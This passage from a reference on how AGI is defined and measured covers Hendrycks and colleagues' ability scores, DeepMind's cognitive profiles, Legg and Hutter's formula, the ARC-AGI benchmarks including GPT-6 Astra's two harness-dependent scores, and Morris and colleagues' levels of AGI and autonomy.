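The ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀. M is the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the weakest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages M over values of p from −1 to 1. On an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had a total of 58%, this method gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

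Fourati's figures depend on how he handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, or floor, and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. With GPT-5's current scores, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives 15%, one ten-thousandth gives 24% and one billionth gives 8%. Nothing about GPT-5 determines which floor is right. Without a floor, a single zero sharply lowers his combined measure. A system with full marks in nine abilities and a true zero in the tenth would average 90% but score only about 36% on that measure.

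Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities and can be close by accident. His underlying objection, that people's abilities depend on one another, is better. Poor working memory, for example, can hold back reasoning and learning.

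The same problem recurs within each ability. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning when the parts of that ability are averaged with their official weights, but Fourati gets 19% with a weighted geometric mean and 5% with an unweighted one, because GPT-5 scored zero on adapting to feedback. Dividing an ability into more parts tends to expose more zeros, which can lower the geometric mean even if the system performs no differently.

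The choice of combining rule makes no difference at the definition's threshold of 100%, because under any of these rules a system reaches 100% only if it does so on every ability. The choice does affect claims about progress, such as "halfway to AGI", and any pass mark below 100%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, forecasts when a model will score above 95%. A system with no memory storage could not average 95%, but one with half marks for storage and full marks for everything else would.

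Even with equal weights, the total score depends on how the abilities are divided. Three of the ten abilities concern memory. If they counted as one ability, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 65%. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one instead, it would fall to 47%, and a researcher could defend either grouping.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one of many reasonable choices and that the total could mislead. For example, a system could score 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, which would give it a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. They also acknowledge that the examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, that the knowledge tests cover only selected subjects, and that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

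### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. They report ten results as a profile, without combining them into a total.

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between strategies. They add two faculties that each require several basic ones at once, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and reading are not listed separately, although each is worth a tenth of the 2025 score. The list also omits speed because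 it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it across all the faculties.

Under this method, researchers first test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, vary in format and range from easy to very hard for people. Developers should never have seen the questions, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. The researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

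Some averaging remains, because each faculty still needs a score. Burnell and colleagues suggest either combining the results of the faculty's tasks or using item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. They also want every score to have a margin of uncertainty, partly because an AI system can give very different answers when asked the same question again.

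They describe three possible profiles: below the human median on at least one faculty, above the median on all ten, and at the 99th percentile on all ten. They do not name any of these as the threshold for AGI, and even a system with the last profile would need further scrutiny, since no sample of people captures everything humans can do. Although they do not combine the scores into a total, all three profiles depend on the system's weakest faculty, so they still favour the strictest rule for combining scores.

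That rule is much harder to satisfy than the word "median" suggests. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The faculties are related in people, so the proportion is higher. It would be one in eleven if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5. A system could therefore fail this standard and still have a stronger profile than most people.

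The method cannot yet produce a trustworthy profile because many of the tests it needs do not exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on the answers. In March 2026 the researchers announced a contest on the data science platform Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes, for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

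One of the winning entries was Turn Bench, a set of simple games for testing executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of its two developers, describes the games. In one group, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them later, and the goal changes partway through. The other group resembles a Pokémon battle with hidden rules about which creature beats which. All five people who tried the games found them easy, but some leading language models struggled. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote that starting a farm had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish the farm and kept building.

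The games test whether a player can abandon a failing plan, which most benchmarks of knowledge or coding don't. But a sample of five people is far from the large, representative one that Burnell and colleagues want, and the games don't isolate a single faculty. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn, then wasted about ten turns testing worse ones. When the rules reversed, it failed to adjust. zxsimon attributes this to both weak working memory and inflexibility. Nobody seems to have published a profile of any model on all ten faculties yet.

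### Human tests applied to machines

A short test of a person is useful because human abilities tend to go together, so the result indicates much more than the test measures. Decades of research connect test scores with success at work. Someone who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday, but GPT-5 gets full marks for calculus and none for remembering such a conversation. Evidence that a test predicts what people can do therefore doesn't show that it predicts what a machine can do, and zxsimon notes that little comparable research exists for language models.

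A test can also measure a different ability in a machine than in a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known IQ test, shows patterns of shapes with one piece missing. It tests reasoning in people because nearly everyone who takes it can see the shapes without effort. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people on the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same problems as written descriptions, which put them above most people. In another experiment, an engineer enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' scores fell sharply. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' main weakness was probably in perception. If so, some of the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning should be counted as lost for vision.

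Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many narrow abilities directly, so they rely less on inferring one ability from another. They also cite research by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, who found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. This is some evidence that machine abilities also rise together, but it doesn't show that they divide into the same broad abilities as human ones. Larger training runs could improve many unrelated skills at once.

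Tests of the abilities people normally have can also measure some that general intelligence doesn't require. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, 16 were for visual processing, auditory processing, and working memory for images and sound. A well-educated adult who has been blind from birth would lose all ten points for visual processing without being any less generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They also expect that some human abilities will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop abilities missing from their list. They call the list a starting point and say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

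Contamination is a more practical problem. If a model has trained on a test's questions or close copies of them, a high score may reflect memory more than the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes inflate their results in this way. They advise graders to rephrase questions or write similar new ones. This is easier when the definition describes tasks and does not depend on a fixed dataset. Burnell and colleagues prefer secret questions. Secrecy gives stronger protection, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions, so independent checks matter, especially when the organisation designing the tests also builds AI systems.

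### Workarounds for missing memory

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Their main example is memory. Current models do not normally learn anything permanent from conversations after training, but they can take in a very large amount of text at once, so developers have them reread a project's entire history at every step. In the terms of CHC theory, this uses working memory in place of long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this approach takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

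Another workaround is to let a model search for facts it can't reliably recall. This reduces invented answers, but in their view it hides both the model's poor access to its own knowledge and its lack of a lasting record of experience.

People use workarounds too. Lawyers look up cases and doctors keep notes, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. The two proposals seem to differ on whether such aids should count. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, while Burnell and colleagues want to know how well it keeps track of information over time, by whatever mechanism. Yet the 2025 tests of storage consist of questions about past conversations, and a system that saved a good written summary of each conversation might answer many of them without any change to the model. If workarounds fail over long periods, systems that rely on them should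 do badly on a test lasting several weeks, and graders would not need to decide what counts as genuine memory. Such a test would be slow and expensive, particularly with a human sample for comparison.

Forecasts based on the 2025 definition also disagree most about memory. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close almost all of GPT-5's other gaps. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. But they think memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024. Khoja estimates a 50% chance of a total score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and later added that newer models had made him more confident. The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that the score of zero for memory storage makes it impossible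 to predict when AGI will arrive.

"Impossible" may be too strong, but a forecaster cannot extend a trend from two scores of zero, so Khoja's dates depend on his judgement of how hard the missing breakthrough will be. The gap seems to have persisted after GPT-5. In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester wrote in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that GPT-6 Astra learned during a single session but lost that learning when the run ended. Forrester still called Astra a "competent" AGI, because learning within one session counts under its own definition.

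## Definitions based on learning new skills

Some researchers go further than Forrester and put learning at the centre of the definition. They see intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, and think that a set of trained skills is little evidence of it. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher François Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places. A model trained on every task its developers could think of would have many skills, but those skills would not show how well it could handle an unfamiliar task.

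### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most general definition of this kind is a formula. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, and his colleague Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that observes and acts, and an environment responds to its actions with new observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a sum:

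Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that pay out a limited total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1 in the example below.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
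- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they want the measure to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn the rules to earn much reward.

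A toy version has two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always gives a reward, while in the second, the reward alternates between the buttons. Suppose their shortest programs are 2 and 5 bits long, respectively (real ones would be longer). One agent always presses left. The other tries both buttons and works out the pattern, so it misses some reward at the start.

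| Environment | Weight | Reward for the agent that always presses left | Reward for the agent that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Paying button alternates | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.266** | **0.228** |

The agent that learns nothing scores higher because the simpler environment has eight times the weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the full measure likewise gives very high weight to the simplest problems. But the full measure also includes an environment in which the *right* button always gives a reward. If that environment also takes 2 bits, the learner's total rises to 0.428 while the other agent's stays at 0.266.

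The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for alternating, the two programs might take 4 and 3 bits, and the learner would then score higher, 0.163 to 0.125, even without the extra environment. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter count in K's favour. But a few bits can reverse a ranking, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial".

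Nobody can calculate the full sum, both because it is infinite and because K(μ) is incomputable. Confirming K(μ) requires checking that no shorter program simulates μ, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes the measure's incomputability to this obstacle, known as the halting problem. The highest-scoring agent, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, is also incomputable. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter suggest a substitute for K that could make a practical test possible. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a test with automatically generated environments for agents of very different speeds, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

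Legg and Hutter's formula does not mention human beings, which suits their aim of a measure that works for machines very unlike people. It applies equally to animals. But omitting humans is a drawback for a definition of AGI, because the formula provides a scale without a threshold. Using a person's score as the threshold might not help much, because people evolved to cope with a tiny share of all computable environments and could do badly on the rest.

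### Chollet's argument about prior knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building the solution into the system or supplying almost unlimited training data. If two chess programs play equally well, one after 100 games of practice and the other after 100 million, the first seems to be a far better learner, unless its programmers gave it a library of openings. To compare how well two systems learn, a tester has to account for what each knew beforehand and how much practice it had.

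Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", as summarized by ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition restores the human comparison that Legg and Hutter left out. It also makes Bach's complaint about how much text today's models need for training more precise.

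### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the first version of his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid in every pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, so the extra knowledge of an educated person gives little advantage. Memorised answers don't help either, because every task has a different rule.

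ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer reasoning, often with several rules applied in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. ARC Prize tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people and describes them as 100% solvable by humans, which does not mean that each person could solve them all. The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses why only two to five out of nine people might find the intended solution to a task.

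AI systems took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little as long as they answered immediately. In 2024 contestants reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a model during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made the decisive advance. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 1–2%. GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9%, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, along with 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

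A model can score highly without learning each rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, explains how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its best evidence is from Google's Gemini 3, which received the grids as numbers in a prompt that didn't mention ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the benchmark's own colours for those numbers. Gemini had clearly seen plenty of ARC-AGI material, but this evidence doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

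### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models, and 55 are reserved for competitions.

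The developers made the private games unlike the public ones so that practice would help less. They also checked the games for novelty with a test similar in idea to Kolmogorov complexity. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take:

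level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here *a* is the system's number of actions and *h* is the number for the median person among those who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs twice the actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. With weights of 1 to 5, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. It would get 67% if the score depended only on which levels it completed. A system can't score more than the weighted share of levels it has completed, so efficient play on early levels can't make up for failure on later ones.

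ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. "100% solvable by humans" therefore means that at least two people finished each game. In the records for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score on these games at 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low figure, but its estimate fits the records much better than the newsletter writer Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

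The human baseline is higher than it sounds because each level's median excludes people who gave up on that level. The baseline was even higher at launch, when ARC Prize based it on the second-best player, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize also capped the score for each level at 100%. It changed both rules in April 2026, partly because one lucky early choice could determine the baseline for a level. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

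| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | The same, with more steps | Learn a game without instructions |
| Human time | 30 seconds on average | 300 seconds on average | 7.4 minutes for the median attempt |
| What the score measures | Tasks solved | Tasks solved | Levels completed and actions used |
| Early AI score | About 20% | 0–2% | Below 1% |
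| Recent AI score | 97.5% | 90.4% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

ARC-AGI-3 remained unsolved for only about six months. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5% under the revised rules. Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores in September.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested the early models with a plain harness because a specialised one can contain much of the solution. For example, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game that the researchers had not seen. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such a harness mostly measure the intelligence of the people who designed it.

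OpenAI objected in July that the plain harness was holding its models back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from the grids and its own brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Opus 5's 30.2%, which some coverage compared with this score, came from a different, harder set of games.

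Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparison harder, but said this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

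The foundation therefore tested Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
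|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best score without the adapter, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The same article corrected a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large gain in about two months.

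The Standard harness score is more useful for comparing companies, since every model gets the same interface. The adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, then extended the program to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

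ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but did not call Astra AGI. It had said at launch that saturating the benchmark (scoring so high that little is left to measure) would not prove that a system was AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of the real world. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

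This position is consistent, but it limits what the benchmark can show. In 2025 the project team wrote that AI was not AGI as long as people still learned the games better, and in 2026 it called its human data "the receipt" for the absence of AGI. Under that reasoning, a low score counts against AGI, but a high score only removes one objection. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) concluded from evidence of 2024 and 2025 that current systems did not meet a skill-acquisition definition, citing a contest entry that had solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. That evidence is now obsolete. But "any skill a human can" covers far more than 55 games, so no score can show that a system meets the definition until someone specifies a sample of skills that would be enough.

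### Whether efficiency matters

People who define AGI by economically valuable work have good reasons to ignore how efficiently a system learns. A customer who wants a good translation doesn't care how many books the translator had to read. A company can also train a model once and copy it millions of times, so even very inefficient learning may cost little per user.

Efficient learning matters more when examples are scarce or mistakes have serious consequences. A doctor facing a new disease, for example, can't wait for a million cases. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and a program can check their answers exactly, as in much of coding. People therefore have to assemble the data and build the checks for each new field. A system that could learn a new field as people do wouldn't need this preparation.

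*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats "action efficiency" as another name for learning efficiency, but the benchmark counts only actions and leaves out time, computation and money. Astra was roughly twice as efficient as people in actions, but its best run cost about $342 per game, while a human tester cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's cost was therefore about 27 times higher, though it will probably fall.

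The omission of earlier experience is harder to fix. Chollet originally argued that skill means little without knowing how much training went into it, yet scoring starts at the first move of the game. ARC Prize relies on the games' novelty to make earlier training unhelpful. If that works, Astra did learn each game quickly, but it had far more prior training than any of the human players, so its result doesn't answer Bach's complaint.

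ARC Prize had also expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. But once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it generally needed about as many actions as a person. The score therefore seems to depend mainly on whether a system works out the rules at all.

### Whether puzzles represent learning in general

Puzzles without words or facts help separate learning from prior knowledge. A student who does well in a new history course may already have known the history, but hardly anybody knows the rules of an invented game. However, learning to nurse, negotiate or speak Portuguese involves other people, ambiguous feedback and changing goals, which these puzzles lack. As with the cognitive tests, nobody has shown that a machine's results on puzzles predict how well it learns anything else.

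Practice on similar games could also raise scores without improving learning in general. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 and was statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. However, his test can't show what Anthropic used in training, and ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning. Still, new types of puzzle are a better test of general learning than more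 games in a known format.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from learning. Human players see a coloured picture, while models receive a text version of the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could nearly master a game in the same text format once it had the Duke harness. That result shows that a model can cope with the format when people supply a strategy, but the format could still affect a model that has to find its own.

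### Learning that lasts

None of the ARC-AGI benchmarks tests continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after deployment. ARC-AGI-3 requires some memory within a game, since later levels depend on earlier ones. But the benchmark scores each game separately and doesn't measure whether a system remembers a game weeks later or gets better at new games after playing fifty others.

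Astra's two scores suggest that this gap matters. At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points higher when it kept its reasoning and summarised its history, even though most people who finish a game do so in a few minutes. Learning a job takes months and requires retaining much more, but Forrester noted that Astra keeps none of its learning after a run ends.

Whether AGI requires continual learning depends on the definition. Few people would say that a person with severe amnesia who can still reason perfectly well lacks general intelligence, but that person could not train as an electrician. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, so taken literally, it requires learning that lasts at least as long as human training.

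Developers could reply that they regularly train new models, which can include lessons from the old ones. In that case the company learns, but the system a customer is using doesn't improve until the next release. It also can't learn the habits of one office unless someone puts them into its training data or notes. ARC Prize's definition would presumably allow such notes if the system wrote and used them without help.

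A modified ARC-AGI-3 could test this directly. People and AI systems could play half the levels of a game, spend three weeks on other work and then play the rest, with the same notes available to both. Because people forget too, ARC Prize could not use its current human baselines and would have to bring its testers back.

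## Choosing the human comparison and the pass mark

ARC Prize compared AI systems with members of the public, while GDPval compared them with experienced professionals. A system that matched either group could be called "human-level", but the professionals are much harder to match. Aguilera Briones argues that choices like this, implicit in phrases such as "better than the average human", largely determine the conclusion.

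### Five meanings of "human level"

"Human level" can refer to at least five comparisons, which set very different standards on any task that takes training, such as translating Portuguese contracts into English.

| Comparison | What a system has to match or beat |
|---|---|
| Median adult | Someone who knows no Portuguese |
| Well-educated adult | Someone who may remember some school Spanish |
| Median skilled worker | An ordinary professional translator |
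| Best expert in each field | The best legal translator alive |
| All experts together | A team of translators and lawyers who check one another's work |

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 adults translate for a living, and that all 30 translate better than everyone else. A system then has to outperform 500 people to match the median adult, 985 to match the median translator and 997 to reach the top tenth of translators. A system at the 95th percentile of all adults would still be worse than every professional. A system at the 99th percentile would outperform 990 adults, including 20 of the 30 translators, which would put it at about the 67th percentile of the profession.

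The gap is smaller for tasks that nearly everyone practises, such as following a conversation. For some abilities, such as remembering yesterday's conversations, there is no skilled group to compare with because no profession specialises in them.

The median skilled worker is also a different person for each task. An ordinary translator is probably a poor tax accountant and a worse programmer, so nobody reaches the professional median in most fields. A system that did would roughly match a whole workforce and be far more versatile than any one person, even if it were never better than an ordinary professional at anything.

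Comparing a system with all experts together is harder still, because groups can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner. A system could beat the best expert in every field one at a time and still lose to a well-run company. But a developer could also have many copies of the system work together, so a fair comparison would probably be between a team of people and a team of copies.

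### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

The best-known scale of AGI compares AI systems with skilled workers. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, where they reviewed nine earlier definitions, including the Turing test, OpenAI's charter and Suleyman's money test. They concluded that a good definition should follow six principles.

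- **Capabilities, not processes.** It should concern what a system can do. A system need not think as people do, or be conscious.
- **Generality and performance.** It should require both. A model that can attempt any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong is general without being good enough.
- **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** Physical skills make a system more general but are not required. Learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are.
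- **Potential, not deployment.** A system that can do the work qualifies even if laws or customs keep it out of use.
- **Ecological validity.** The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, including art and social life, even when they are hard to score automatically.
- **The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.** It should have levels, like the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars.

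The resulting scale has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. It is unrelated to OpenAI's five-level scale. Morris and colleagues chose the example systems, so the right-hand column shows the state of AI in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
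| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The spelling and grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
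| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this would be ASI |

"Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so the comparison group for a test of written English is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They called these ratings approximate because nobody had built the benchmark needed for a firm classification.

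Morris and colleagues also used their scale to sort earlier definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits Emerging AGI, while most traditional definitions fit Competent AGI best. Morris and colleagues matched the definition in OpenAI's charter with Virtuoso AGI, which is debatable. That placement makes sense if "outperform humans" means outperforming nearly everyone who does the job, but if it means outperforming the typical worker, a system just above the Competent threshold would qualify.

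The scale compares models with unskilled people at Level 1 (Emerging) and with skilled people at Level 2. In the translation example, Level 1 covers everything from an adult who knows no Portuguese to a professional just below the median. A model could therefore improve from useless to good enough for professional work without moving up a level. An ordinary adult would also rate as Emerging at best on most specialised tasks.

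Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled people. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But the Expert level requires outperforming 90% of adults who can draw, which is a much harder test.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because the same system can work under close supervision in one setting and alone in another.

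| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely once there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
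| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person guides it | Advancing science, as in protein folding | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts alone | Virtuoso AGI or ASI |

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible but not necessarily desirable. A driving school, for example, may want a car with no automation.

Developers have since given AI more freedom than the last column might suggest. Agents in the Remote Labor Index, for example, work through whole freelance projects on their own. Working alone does not necessarily put them at Level 5, which Morris and colleagues reserve for systems that people can trust without continuous oversight and that consult someone when they should.

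### One set of scores, several verdicts

Changing a few words in the pass mark can reverse the verdict on a system. The invented system from the start of this reference scores at the 95th percentile on nine abilities and the 20th on the tenth, so its average percentile is 87.5.

| Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Average at or above the 50th percentile | Pass |
| Median or better on most abilities | Pass |
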